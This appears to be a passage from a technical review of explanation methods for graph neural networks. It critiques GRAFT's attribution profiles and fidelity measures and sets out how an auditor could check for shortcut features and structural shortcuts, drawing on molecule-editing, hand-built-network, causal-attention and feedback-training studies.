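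Their test also most resembles the easiest of Adebayo and colleagues' conditions, in which the user knows the signal. The experimenters already knew which column was z and had a program look up its rank, so nobody had to recognise z as suspicious. In a real audit of Cora, the auditor would have to decide which of 140 entries, 20 for each of seven classes, don't belong. Sahoo and Mishra did ask people to rate GRAFT's written rules, including how useful they would be for auditing, but did not ask anyone to find a planted shortcut.

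| Control | Adebayo and colleagues, images | Sahoo and Mishra, graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check that the model uses the signal | yes, the spurious score | no |
| Models that do not rely on the signal | yes | no |
| Repeated training | five models per condition | one per pair |
| Users who do not know the signal | yes | no users |

Sahoo and Mishra could easily add the missing normal model by shuffling z among the nodes during training, so that the model has no reason to use it, and then restoring the original values before running GRAFT. In the restored graph, a frequency count would still put z at or near the top for the target class. If GRAFT ranked z much lower for this model than for one trained on the original values, that would be direct evidence for the claim that gradients reflect a feature's use as well as its frequency.

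To compute a spurious score for an image, the experimenter adds the tag and sees whether the prediction changes. For a graph, the experimenter must also decide whether to add z to the node alone or to its neighbours as well. On Squirrel, changing only the node would hardly affect a GCN, even if the GCN relied heavily on the average z of the neighbourhood. Reporting both versions would show whether the model uses z on the node itself, through its neighbours, or not at all.

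These controls would not require much computing. Sahoo and Mishra trained the 260 models for their main evaluation in less than two hours, so training 100 models that rely on z and 100 that don't would be feasible. A study with auditors would take more work, but it would test GRAFT for the use they propose. The planted feature would need an ordinary name, such as a surname or a city, because anyone would flag a feature named "z". Some auditors would get a profile from a model that relies on the feature, and others would get one from a model that doesn't. Half of each group would hear beforehand that there might be a shortcut.

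## Checking whether the model uses a highly ranked feature

If "toronto" ranks second in the class profile for Neural Networks, the model may rely on the word, or Integrated Gradients may have overstated its importance. *WOMBAT* notes that when an explanation method highlights something unexpected, the attribution alone can't show whether the model has learned a shortcut or the method has made an error. Computing more attributions of the same kind won't resolve this. An auditor has to alter the input and check whether the prediction changes, or test the method on a network whose rule is already known.

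### Masking features

Sahoo and Mishra's own check is masking, which means setting features to zero. For retained accuracy (Fid−), the measure in the earlier comparisons, the program masks everything except a class's top 20 features. Accuracy drop (Fid+) is the accuracy the model loses when the program masks those 20 and keeps the rest. If $T$ is the set of top features,

$$\mathrm{Fid}^- = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{only } T), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^+ = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{all features}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{all except } T)$$

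Higher values are better for both. Other papers, including *WOMBAT*, define Fid− as the loss from keeping only $T$, so lower values are better.

Sahoo and Mishra describe Fid− as the fraction of the model's accuracy that remains, but their numbers look like plain accuracy averaged over the classes. On Squirrel, Fid− for 20 random features is 0.202, which is chance level for five classes. A GraphSAGE model with all its features reaches only 0.315 accuracy there, so if Fid− were a fraction, a model reduced to chance would score about 0.63.

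In a linear model, masking and Integrated Gradients measure the same thing. Let the logit be $f(x) = b + \sum_i a_i x_i$. The gradient for feature $i$ is $a_i$ everywhere on the path from zero, so $\mathrm{IG}_i = a_i x_i$. Masking the features in $T$ removes their terms from the sum, and keeping only $T$ adds the same terms to the baseline:

$$f(x) - f(x^{-T}) = \sum_{i \in T} a_i x_i = \sum_{i \in T} \mathrm{IG}_i, \qquad f(x^{T}) - f(0) = \sum_{i \in T} a_i x_i = \sum_{i \in T} \mathrm{IG}_i$$

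Here $x^{-T}$ is the input without $T$ and $x^{T}$ is the input with only $T$. Suppose the logit for Neural Networks is 1, plus 2 if the paper contains "backpropagation" and 3 if it contains "toronto". A paper with both words scores 6. Without "toronto" it scores 3, a drop of 3. With only "toronto" it scores 4, which is 3 more than an empty paper.

Sahoo and Mishra state this result for any GNN whose last layer is linear. That condition is too weak, because a ReLU in an earlier layer makes the logit non-linear in the words. The equality fails if even two words interact. In the table, a paper contains both words, so a = b = 1.

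| Logit | Attribution of a | Logit lost without a | Logit gained from a alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), where either word is enough | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1), where both words are needed | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

In GRAFT's results, the two measures disagree in both directions. On Coauthor-Physics, GCN models keep an accuracy of 0.785 with only the top features but lose just 0.062 without them, evidently because other words among the 8,415 can take their place. On Wisconsin, GCN models lose 0.321 without the top features but reach an accuracy of only 0.286 with those features alone, not far above the chance level of 0.20. An auditor who used only one measure would misjudge how much these features matter.

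The linear result also applies only to a single logit. Accuracy depends on which logit is highest, so masking a word that raises every logit equally changes no predictions. The result holds only if the program masks the same features that it attributed. In the earlier example, where the suspected shortcut z was present only on a neighbour, z's attribution on the node itself is 0, but deleting z from the whole graph lowers the logit by 2. Masking a suspected word throughout the graph can therefore detect a contribution that GRAFT's formula misses.

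Sahoo and Mishra use the linear result to explain why retained accuracy rises with the number of features kept. If every feature in the profile has a non-negative attribution, adding another cannot lower the logit. On Cora, retained accuracy rises from 0.584 with 5 features to 0.680 with 10 and 0.793 with 20. They write that the rise holds for all 13 datasets and all four architectures, but the table they cite covers only three datasets and one architecture, GCN. On Wisconsin, retained accuracy falls from 0.238 to 0.222 before rising to 0.286.

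### Comparison with frequent and random words

A masking score is hard to interpret on its own. Sahoo and Mishra compared GRAFT's features with those from their frequency baseline and with 20 features drawn at random.

| Dataset and model | Fid−, GRAFT | Fid−, frequency | Fid−, random | Fid+, GRAFT | Fid+, frequency | Fid+, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 0.793 | 0.773 | 0.153 | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.052 |
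| PubMed, GraphSAGE | 0.806 | 0.683 | 0.344 | 0.164 | 0.160 | 0.065 |
| Coauthor-CS, GraphSAGE | 0.903 | 0.924 | 0.068 | 0.168 | 0.206 | 0.057 |
| Computers, GraphSAGE | 0.541 | 0.459 | 0.124 | 0.306 | 0.284 | 0.048 |
| Squirrel, GAT | 0.351 | 0.311 | 0.202 | 0.087 | 0.096 | 0.064 |

GRAFT clearly beats random selection on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, Squirrel, the margins are small. But random selection is a weak baseline, because most papers in Cora will contain none of 20 words chosen at random from its vocabulary.

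The comparison with frequency is much closer. GRAFT retains more accuracy on four datasets and less on Coauthor-CS. For accuracy drop, Sahoo and Mishra count differences below 0.01 as ties, which gives GRAFT one win, one loss and three ties. According to the caption, the table comes from a single training run, seed 0, but GRAFT's retained accuracies are averages over five runs. Another table lists GRAFT's retained accuracy on Cora for seed 0 as 0.775. If the frequency score of 0.773 comes from that run, GRAFT's advantage on Cora is 0.002.

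A list of frequent words, made without looking at the model, can thus do about as well as GRAFT, so a high masking score is weak evidence that a ranking reflects this particular model. Sahoo and Mishra accept this but go too far in arguing that the scores measure only whether the data contain features that distinguish the classes. The scores also depend on the model, because the trained GNN makes the predictions in the test. If it ignored all 20 words, keeping only those words would leave its accuracy at chance level. However, the test doesn't show how much each word contributes, so a surname in fourth place could account for most of the retained accuracy or for none of it.

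Some of the retained accuracies are also suspiciously high. On CiteSeer, GraphSAGE models reach 0.655 with all 3,703 features but 0.775 with 20 features per class. The program may be testing each class's papers with that class's own word list. A database paper would then keep only database words, so the input would depend on the paper's true label. The score may also include papers from the training set, on which the model does better. Sahoo and Mishra do not describe the procedure in enough detail to tell. Testing all the papers with a single list that combines every class's words would rule out the first explanation.

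### Inputs unlike the training data

More generally, masking produces inputs unlike any the model saw in training. For example, it might leave a paper with only two of its 20 vocabulary words, and the paper's neighbours would lose most of their words too. If the prediction changes, the missing words may have been important, or the model may be responding oddly to nearly empty papers.

Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, separated these two effects for edges. They took graph-classification tasks where the correct explanation was known, kept the edges in that explanation, and suppressed the messages along the other edges. The networks' internal representations still shifted, so a poor choice of edges could not be the cause. They traced the shift to the messages shrinking, an effect that accumulates from layer to layer. Their method instead replaces a message with random noise of the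 same size. On a ring-counting task, suppressing the messages degraded the prediction by 0.57 on a normalised scale, while the noise degraded it by 0.02. They did not test node features, but setting most of a paper's words to zero also shrinks the first layer's input.

For node features, a simple alternative is to shuffle a feature's values among the nodes. In *Adaptive Node Feature Selection for Graph Neural Networks*, Navarro, Azizpour and Segarra (2026) measure a feature's importance by how much accuracy falls after the shuffle. In a citation graph such as Cora, shuffling keeps the number of papers that contain a word the same but breaks the word's connection to the labels, the links and the other words. They also ranked features by setting each one to zero, and compared the two rankings by keeping only the top features and training the model further on those. On Cora, the top 2% of words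 gave an accuracy of 79.2% when ranked by shuffling and 76.1% when ranked by zeroing, compared with 85.8% for all the words. Zeroing also did worse on three heterophilic graphs of web pages, where they argue that it can underestimate the importance of relevant features.

Feng and colleagues likewise shuffle masked features within each graph and average the predictions over ten shuffles. They still caution that the disturbance may affect the scores, and they use the scores only to compare methods under the same procedure. Shuffling can also create odd inputs, such as a theory paper that contains "chromosome". Overall accuracy can miss the effect of a rare word. If 2% of papers contain "toronto", shuffling the word directly changes about 4% of papers, so accuracy may hardly move even if the word decides the prediction wherever it occurs. The auditor should count changed predictions among the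 affected papers and their neighbours.

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) lists other remedies, including randomising the removal, fine-tuning the model for the evaluation, and retraining it on the altered graphs. Retraining lets the model adapt to incomplete inputs, but the result describes a different model. An auditor who deletes "toronto" and retrains learns whether a new model can do without the word, but the original model may still depend on it completely.

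Even a well-designed masking score can be high for the wrong explanation. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) points out that an explanation padded with redundant edges can preserve the prediction and so score well on sufficiency. GRAFT limits this by fixing the number of features at 20, but 20 is 4% of the features in PubMed and 0.2% of those in Coauthor-Physics, so the scores aren't comparable between datasets. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* cites work from 2026 that constructed explanations that score well without explaining the model at all.

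### Training a separate classifier on the selected features

Sahoo and Mishra also used what they call a transfer classifier. They combined the top features of all the classes into one list and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on those features alone, without using the links between nodes. They compared its accuracy with that of logistic regressions trained on the most frequent features and on all features. The table shows four of the ten datasets they report, with the GNN's accuracy in the last column.

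| Dataset | GRAFT features | Frequent features | All features | GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 0.271 | 0.185 | 0.281 | 0.315 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 0.708 | 0.784 | 0.881 | 0.935 |
| Cora | 0.496 | 0.486 | 0.468 | 0.785 |
| Wisconsin | 0.777 | 0.863 | 0.726 | 0.741 |

Sahoo and Mishra highlight Squirrel, where the 5% of features chosen by GRAFT give nearly the accuracy of the full set. This is a real gain over choosing features by frequency, but the frequent features scored 0.185, no better than guessing among five classes of equal size. On Coauthor-Physics, the frequent features scored 0.076 higher than GRAFT's. Sahoo and Mishra explain that thousands of features each contribute a little on this dataset, so a short list loses too much. That explains why both lists fall short of the full set, but not why GRAFT's list does worse than an equally short list of frequent words.

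In the main text, GRAFT's features win on four of six datasets. The full table in the appendix covers ten datasets, and each method wins on five.

More importantly for an audit, this test does not show that the GNN uses the selected features, because the logistic regression learns its own weights from the labels. If the GNN recognises Reinforcement Learning by "reward" and ignores "policy", a list containing only "policy" could still produce an accurate logistic regression, because the word is informative whether or not the GNN uses it. With all the words, the logistic regression reaches an accuracy of 0.468 on Cora and the GNN reaches 0.785, so the two models differ substantially.

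The test can't separate shortcuts from legitimate features either. The planted feature from the previous section would be an excellent input for a transfer classifier, so a profile full of shortcuts could score higher than one full of relevant words.

### Editing molecules to test an attribution

An early study of graph models shows how a targeted change can test what an attribution suggests. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) asked whether networks that predict which molecules bind to a protein learn the right chemistry. The correct answer is rarely known for real proteins, so they invented 16 binding rules, each combining up to four of ten chemical groups with "and", "or" and "not". One rule counts a molecule as binding if it contains a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring.

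They applied the rules to real molecules from a public database, using 1,200 molecules for each combination of groups. For a rule with two groups, the combinations were both groups, only the first, only the second, and neither. They held back about a tenth of the molecules in each combination for testing, then trained two kinds of graph network on each rule, a graph convolution model and a message passing neural network (MPNN).

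They explained the predictions using Integrated Gradients with an all-zero molecule as the baseline. They made this baseline neutral by adding empty molecules to every training batch, half labeled "binding" and half labeled "not binding", so that the network gave an empty molecule a probability of 0.5. GRAFT does not include this step.

McCloskey and colleagues evaluated the networks with two scores. The model AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random binding molecule above a random non-binding one. The attribution-AUC is the probability that a random atom belonging to the rule gets a higher attribution than a random atom outside it. For groups that must be absent, they first reversed the signs of the attributions. On both scores, 1 is perfect and random ranking would give 0.5. The table shows four of the 16 rules.

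| Rule for binding | Model AUC, graph convolution | Attribution-AUC, graph convolution | Model AUC, MPNN | Attribution-AUC, MPNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alcohol, no fluoride and no ether | 1.0 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

Nearly all the networks predicted almost perfectly, and the lowest model AUC for any rule was 0.94. The attributions were good for simple rules but tended to worsen with more complicated ones, with a low of 0.60. McCloskey and colleagues saw that the poor attributions could mean either that Integrated Gradients had failed or that the networks had not learned the rules.

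McCloskey and colleagues looked for molecules whose attributions fell on the wrong atoms and edited those atoms. One molecule satisfied the rule for amine, ether and phenyl, and the network gave it a binding probability of 0.97. Several ring atoms outside the rule had unexpected attributions, so they changed those atoms and inserted a carbon between them and the amine. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but its probability fell to 0.20. In a molecule for another rule, the attributions fell on a carbonyl group that wasn't part of the rule. Changing that group's double bond to a single bond lowered the probability from 0.97 to 0.018, although the molecule still satisfied the rule.

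If the networks had followed the rules, these edits would not have changed their predictions. For every rule without a high attribution-AUC, the researchers found at least one edit that did, and they concluded that those networks had learned something else that correlated with the rule in the data. The test molecules came from the same source as the training molecules, so testing on them didn't reveal the problem.

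The successful edits prove that each network departs from its rule somewhere, but they are weaker evidence that the attributions are correct. McCloskey and colleagues searched for edits that worked and did not report how many they tried. They also did not edit atoms with low attributions for comparison, and a fragile network might have changed its prediction after those edits too. The edits therefore do not prove that all of the shortfall in the attribution-AUC comes from the network.

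They then applied the method to ADRB2, a real protein that many drugs target. One hypothesis was that molecules bind to it if they have a benzene ring with a two-carbon chain leading to a positively charged amine. They labelled real molecules according to this hypothesis, which gave 934 positive and 14,290 negative examples, and trained a graph convolution model on them. The model AUC was 1.0, but the attribution-AUC was only 0.11, far worse than random ranking. The attributions consistently highlighted only the charged amine.

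This suggested a different edit that breaks the rule but keeps the amine. The network gave the original molecule a probability of 0.999 and the edited one 0.995, although the edited molecule should have counted as non-binding. In this dataset, the network could get perfect test results without learning the whole pattern. The labels came from the hypothesis, not laboratory measurements, so the result is not evidence of how ADRB2 actually binds. It does show that the collection of molecules allows a shortcut, and McCloskey and colleagues expect the same bias to affect models trained on the real measurements.

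They add that an edited molecule must be chemically possible, since a network may react to an impossible one for reasons unrelated to the atom being tested. Word features are easier to edit because any paper could contain or lack a given word. An auditor can add "toronto" to theory papers and count how many the model reclassifies as Neural Networks. The papers are still about theory, so every switch is an error caused by the word. Repeating the edit with an equally common word that has a low attribution would provide the comparison missing from the molecule study.

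### Networks with known rules

McCloskey and colleagues assumed that Integrated Gradients was faithful and looked for faults in the networks. *WOMBAT* instead uses networks designed to be correct and looks for faults in the explanation methods. It contains 14 graph networks with weights set by hand, each to detect one group of atoms, called a motif. The networks are not trained, so they cannot learn a shortcut. Each was tested on molecules with its motif and on more than five million without it, and made no errors. If an explanation method ranks an atom outside the motif above one inside it, the method is at fault.

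Each network works like a logical circuit. A message passes from one atom to another only if both atoms and the bond between them are of the right type. Later layers combine these small matches into larger ones. The final step, the readout, checks whether any atom has matched the complete motif. *WOMBAT* tests two readouts that give the same classifications. One takes the highest match in the molecule, while the other combines the matches into an output between 0 and 1.

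Integrated Gradients did best with the bounded readout. For 11 of the 14 motifs, it ranked every motif atom above every other atom in all the molecules tested. With the maximum readout, this was true for only one motif, partly because a maximum passes the gradient to a single place, so if a molecule contains the motif twice, one copy gets no attribution. Gradient times input did better with the maximum readout, where its average ranking score was 0.97. It scored 0.50, no better than random, with the bounded readout, where the output is flat around real molecules.

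Even with the bounded readout, Integrated Gradients made mistakes on 173 of 1,137 molecules (about 15%) for one motif. The developers traced one mistake to a nitrogen atom with four carbon neighbours, one of which was not part of the motif. The network has one circuit for nitrogen atoms with three carbon neighbours and another for those with four, so it gives the right answer with or without the extra carbon.

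On the path from the baseline, however, every atom is only partly present. When all features are at a fraction α of their real values, each neighbour sends a message of α³, and the circuit for four neighbours computes ReLU(4α³ − 3). It stays off until α reaches about 0.91. Above that, slightly increasing the extra carbon's features strengthens the signal, and the effect passes through the later layers to the output. The carbon's gradient spikes at around α = 0.98, and Integrated Gradients adds this spike to the carbon's attribution. Integrated Gradients therefore has the same problem as masking, because it relies on inputs that never occur in reality. GRAFT's path also consists of papers in which words are partly present.

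The developers then tried to make the problem worse. For a motif that Integrated Gradients had explained perfectly in all 9,999 molecules, they wrote a second network with six layers instead of one. The extra layers pass the evidence through neighbouring atoms without changing the predictions for real molecules. Integrated Gradients now spread its attribution over atoms outside the motif and ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of molecules. The average ranking score was still 0.97, so most motif atoms remained near the top.

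An auditor can therefore get different profiles from two models that make identical predictions on all real data. Integrated Gradients depends only on the function that a model computes, but that function includes outputs for partly present atoms, and the two models differ in those outputs.

Another experiment used a more conventional layer, related to GIN, in a network that detects whether a molecule contains both fluorine and a carbonyl group. Integrated Gradients did not rank the atoms perfectly in any of 9,999 molecules, and its average score was 0.71. One reason is that this network represents oxygen as a list of zeros, the same as the baseline, so the carbonyl group's oxygen atom got no credit even though the network's output depends on it. The absent words discussed in the earlier section on baselines are missing from a profile for the same reason.

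These results make low attribution scores harder to interpret. A network that follows its rule averaged 0.71, close to the 0.70 that McCloskey and colleagues found for one that didn't. They could not have distinguished the two cases from the scores alone, so the edits were essential to their argument.

*WOMBAT* warns against using its results to rank methods. Hand-built networks can show that a failure is possible and why it happens, but not how common it is in trained GNNs, which the paper leaves as an open question. Its scores also add up the features of each atom, whereas GRAFT ranks features across nodes. A closer test for GRAFT would use a node classifier on a graph like Cora, with weights set by hand so that it relies on ten chosen words for each class, including a few surnames. The test would check whether GRAFT ranks those words highest. *WOMBAT* mentions an earlier benchmark with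 hand-coded node classifiers, but it uses artificial graphs.

### An order for the checks

An auditor who finds "toronto" near the top of a profile should first test that word alone, because a test of the whole top 20 can't isolate its effect. The auditor can delete the word from every paper, run the model once more, and compare the logits before and after, both for papers that contained the word and for papers within two links of one. The auditor can then add "toronto" to papers from other classes and count how many the model reclassifies as Neural Networks. The auditor should repeat both edits with several words that are about as common but have low attributions. If "toronto" changes far more predictions than they do, the model uses it, and possible errors in Integrated Gradients no longer matter for that word.

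Sometimes adding the word changes predictions but deleting it doesn't, probably because other words in the same papers can replace it, as in the example where either word was enough. The auditor can look for words that usually occur with "toronto", such as the names of people who work there, and delete them as a group. If neither adding nor deleting the word has any effect, the auditor can then try shuffling it among papers, which keeps the word as common as before.

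If none of these edits changes the logits, the most likely explanation is that the attribution is wrong. The auditor should then run GRAFT on a hand-built network. Building one takes more work than editing words, but the auditor can reuse it for other models on the same graph.

Retained accuracy and accuracy drop are more useful at the end, for judging how much the profile leaves out. If the model loses little accuracy without the 20 words, it can classify using words that nobody has inspected, so the auditor should read further down the list. The auditor can leave a transfer classifier until last or skip it, because a shortcut would pass that test as easily as a legitimate word.

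## Shortcuts in the graph's structure, and models that separate structure from features

A GNN learns from links as well as words, so deleting every suspicious word from a graph can still leave a shortcut in place. Suppose someone collected the Theory papers in a dataset by following the references of one survey article. Nearly every Theory paper would then have a link to that survey, and a model could recognise the class by the link. A profile made from the papers' own words would not show the shortcut. A profile that also counted neighbours' words would list the survey's vocabulary, which might look relevant to theory.

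A model can also use a feature only when that feature is in a certain position, such as a bromine atom in a particular arrangement of atoms. A ranking gives each feature a single score, so it can't show this condition.

### Low retained accuracy on Chameleon and Squirrel

GRAFT's weakest results may come from models that rely on more than single words. With only the top 20 features per class, the models reach 0.22 to 0.25 accuracy on Chameleon and 0.20 to 0.35 on Squirrel, where guessing among five classes would give 0.20. Sahoo and Mishra suggest that the GNNs may rely mainly on the graph's structure, or that the zero baseline may suit these features poorly, so that the ranking misses the important ones.

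Part of the reason is that the models are poor to begin with. On Squirrel, GraphSAGE reaches 0.315 with all its features and 0.258 with the top ones, so it keeps about half of its margin over guessing. By the same calculation, GAT on Cora keeps about 87%. The ranking leaves out more on Squirrel, but the difference is smaller than it looks from the raw numbers.

On Squirrel, the transfer classifier from the previous section did almost as well with GRAFT's words as with all the words. This is evidence against the baseline explanation, because GRAFT's words should have been much less informative if the baseline had ruined the ranking. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the classifier may use different words from the GNN.

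The structural explanation can't be literally true for every architecture. GAT computes a weighted average of the neighbours' representations, with weights that add up to 1. If all nodes had the same features, all these averages would be equal, and GAT would make the same prediction for every node regardless of the links. The same holds for the version of GraphSAGE that averages. In both architectures, links only determine which nodes' features are combined.

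GCN and GIN can use structure alone. GIN sums over a node's neighbours, so its totals grow with the number of neighbours. GCN's weights add up to different totals for different nodes, such as 1.15 for paper A and 0.91 for paper B in the three-paper example from the first section. GCN and GIN also have the lowest retained accuracy on Squirrel, at 0.204 and 0.200, which fits this explanation. However, models that had learned very little would score the same, and on Chameleon all four architectures have similar retained accuracy.

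A direct test would be to train new models on a graph in which every node has the same features. Any accuracy above guessing would have to come from structure. Sahoo and Mishra do not report such a test.

### Shortcuts in subgraphs

Most research on structural shortcuts concerns graph classification, where a whole graph, such as a molecule, has one label. Sui and colleagues described the problem with a causal diagram:

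$$C \leftarrow G \rightarrow S, \qquad C \rightarrow R \leftarrow S, \qquad R \rightarrow Y$$

The graph $G$ contains a part $C$ that determines the label and a shortcut part $S$. Both affect the model's representation $R$, which produces the prediction $Y$. Because $C$ and $S$ occur together in the data, $C$ can appear to explain a prediction that really depends on $S$. The standard remedy in causal inference, called backdoor adjustment, is to average over the shortcuts at their overall frequency:

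$$P(Y \mid do(C)) = \sum_s P(Y \mid C, s)\,P(s)$$

Here $do(C)$ means that the experimenter sets $C$, instead of observing it together with its usual background.

To test this, Sui and colleagues generated 8,000 graphs in four equal classes. Each graph consisted of a shape that determined its class, such as a house or a cycle, attached to a background that was either a tree or another kind of graph. In the most biased training data, 90% of houses had a tree background, compared with 10% of the other shapes, so 30% of all graphs contained a tree.

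Suppose a model gives the class House a probability of 0.99 for a house with a tree and 0.70 for a house without one. The average probability over the houses in the training data is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.96. With the adjustment, the average is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.79, and the difference of 0.17 comes from the trees.

Their training method, Causal Attention Learning (CAL), splits each graph into a supposedly causal part and a trivial part. It trains the model to predict the label from the causal part and to give every class equal probability from the trivial part. It also combines each causal part with the trivial parts of other graphs and trains the model to still predict the causal part's label. The table shows accuracy in percent on test graphs in which trees were equally common in every class.

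| Model | 10% of training houses with trees | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84.9 | 90.9 | 86.0 |
| GCN with CAL | 89.4 | 95.1 | 93.3 |
| GIN | 87.5 | 96.7 | 89.6 |
| GIN with CAL | 93.2 | 96.9 | 95.3 |
| GAT | 84.6 | 92.7 | 87.6 |
| GAT with CAL | 92.4 | 96.7 | 92.6 |

CAL reduced the harm from biased data, especially for GIN. It also raised GCN's accuracy by four points when the data had no bias, so some of its benefit must have another cause. The gains on real molecules were small. GCN's accuracy on the MUTAG dataset rose from 88.2% to 89.2%, with standard deviations above 7 points.

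The ordinary GCN's errors showed that it had learned to associate trees with the House class. When it misclassified another shape with a tree background, it usually chose House, but it rarely did so for shapes without a tree. An auditor can check any classifier for the same pattern by grouping its errors by background, if someone has recorded the backgrounds.

CAL has no information about which part of the graph is meaningful. In this experiment, it could favour the house because the house predicts the label every time and the tree does not. If every house had a tree and no other shape did, the two would predict the label equally well, and the training objective would not identify the tree as the shortcut.

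### Training with corrected explanations

Human feedback can supply the missing information. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, from August 2026, introduces a method called XIGL, in which an expert marks the nodes that should count. XIGL then trains the model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_j (1-e_j)\,s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

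The first term is the usual classification loss. In the second, $s_j$ is the gradient of the model's log-probabilities at node $j$, and $e_j$ is 1 if the expert marked the node as relevant and 0 otherwise. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. If a shortcut node has a gradient of 3 and a relevant node has a gradient of 1, the fraction is 9/10. Swapping the two gradients lowers it to 1/10. The denominator prevents the model from reducing the penalty by shrinking all its gradients equally.

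The experiments used two datasets with planted shortcuts. The first contained 1,000 random graphs, each with one of two small shapes attached that determined its label. In the training graphs only, a purple node accompanied one class and a cyan node the other. These nodes had a feature value of 100 instead of 1, which made the shortcut very strong. The second dataset was the digits with coloured patches from the section on planted shortcuts. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, with feedback on every training graph.

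| Model | Shapes, no feedback | Shapes, feedback | Digits, no feedback | Digits, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60.4 ± 11.4 | 71.2 ± 20.7 | 26.3 ± 12.6 | 30.6 ± 2.9 |
| GIN | 52.9 ± 4.2 | 74.2 ± 21.2 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 33.4 ± 1.1 |
| GraphSAGE | 56.8 ± 14.2 | 70.5 ± 17.8 | 31.5 ± 6.9 | 30.7 ± 1.9 |
| GAT | 50.9 ± 4.2 | 74.3 ± 18.7 | 22.6 ± 3.9 | 25.3 ± 9.4 |

Guessing would give 50% on the shapes and about 10% on the digits. The 0.2 for GIN is probably a fraction, meaning 20%, because 0.2% would be far below guessing. Feedback raised every model's average on the shapes, but the standard deviations of around 20 points suggest that some runs improved very little. The best result on the digits was only 33%. Sui and colleagues' GIN reached 96.5% on digit graphs without planted colours, so feedback seems to have recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

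Since marking nodes takes time, XIGL can also select which graphs to send to the expert. One strategy picks graphs where the gradient is concentrated on a few nodes, on the theory that shortcuts are simple and lead to confident explanations. With feedback on less than 20% of the training data, GCN scored 64.0% on the shapes using this strategy, compared with 58.1% using random selection. For GIN, random selection did best on both datasets. All feedback came from the known correct answers, so the experiments do not show whether people would recognise the shortcuts.

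When the shortcut is a single word such as "toronto", an auditor can more simply delete the word from the data and train a new model. Feedback on nodes is more useful for shortcuts that don't have their own column to delete.

In *SCL-GNN*, Zhang and Dai (2026) try to reduce spurious correlations in node classification without human feedback. In their example, nodes are researchers, links are collaborations, and the model predicts who works on AI. The model may learn to treat student collaborators as a sign of AI research, and then misclassify an industry researcher who has no students as collaborators.

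Their method measures how strongly a node's representation depends statistically on the class score, then subtracts the representation's gradient-based importance. If the result is positive, it becomes a penalty. With a dependence of 0.8 and an importance of 0.1, the penalty is 0.7. With the same dependence and an importance of 0.9, there is no penalty. As written, the formula does not penalize the correlations that the model uses most, which are the ones an auditor most needs to find.

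### Describing a class through its neighbourhoods

The rules in GNNXEMPLAR can include graph structure directly. For each representative node, Armgaan and colleagues give a large language model a sample of the nodes that this node represents and a sample of other nodes. Each node's summary includes its features and the classes that the GNN predicts for its neighbours at each distance. The language model writes a rule as a short program that returns true or false, then revises it after being shown the nodes that the program misclassified. The explanation for a class joins the rules of its representative nodes with "or".

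One rule for the Neural Networks class in a version of Cora combines words such as "backpropagation" with having neighbours in the same class. The rules agreed with the GNN's predictions for 78% to 93% of test nodes across eight datasets. Three methods that Armgaan and colleagues adapted from graph classification never exceeded 56% and often failed to produce a usable rule.

In one case, a rule exposed a structural shortcut that no ranking of node features could have shown. The nodes of the Questions dataset are users, classed as active or inactive, and the inactive users are mostly linked to active ones. But the rule for the inactive class described users whose neighbours were also inactive. Armgaan and colleagues compared the GNN's predictions with the true labels and found that the GNN was classifying the neighbours as inactive too. It had wrongly learned that inactive users are linked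 to each other. The researchers suggest that this assumption was a useful shortcut because most users are active and are linked to other active users.

The rule still doesn't explain what made the GNN classify the neighbours as inactive, because the neighbours' predicted classes are outputs of the same model. A rule also only has to match the GNN's predictions, so it might mention "backpropagation" when the GNN relies on another word that occurs in the same papers.

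GRAFT could help with this second problem, since a word the model does not respond to gets no attribution. Sahoo and Mishra suggest combining the two methods as GRAFT+, but report no tests of the combination. An auditor could start with GNNXEMPLAR's rules and check whether each word in them also has a high attribution on the nodes the rule covers. The rules would add conditions about neighbours that a profile lacks. The rules could still miss the survey article in the opening example, because the summaries describe neighbours on average rather than individually.

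Das and Heindorf (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features*, explain each class with an example graph that includes both words and links. Their method generates realistic small graphs, typically of 10 to 15 nodes, and selects the one that gets the highest probability for the class. In a citation dataset, such a graph contains authors with keywords, papers and conferences. The reader sees an example that the model classifies confidently, but can't tell which words or links were decisive.

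### Additive models

Instead of explaining a finished GNN, researchers can build one whose feature effects are readable from the start. An additive model learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, extended this idea to graphs. Their model, GNAN, computes the score of node $i$ for class $c$ as

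$$s_c(i) = \sum_j \frac{1}{n_i(d_{ij})}\;\rho_c\!\left(\frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\right)\sum_k f_{k,c}(x_{jk})$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the number of links on the shortest path between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $n_i(d)$ is the number of nodes at distance $d$ from $i$. Small neural networks learn the curve $f_{k,c}$, which gives the effect of feature $k$ on class $c$, and $\rho_c$, which gives the weight of each distance.

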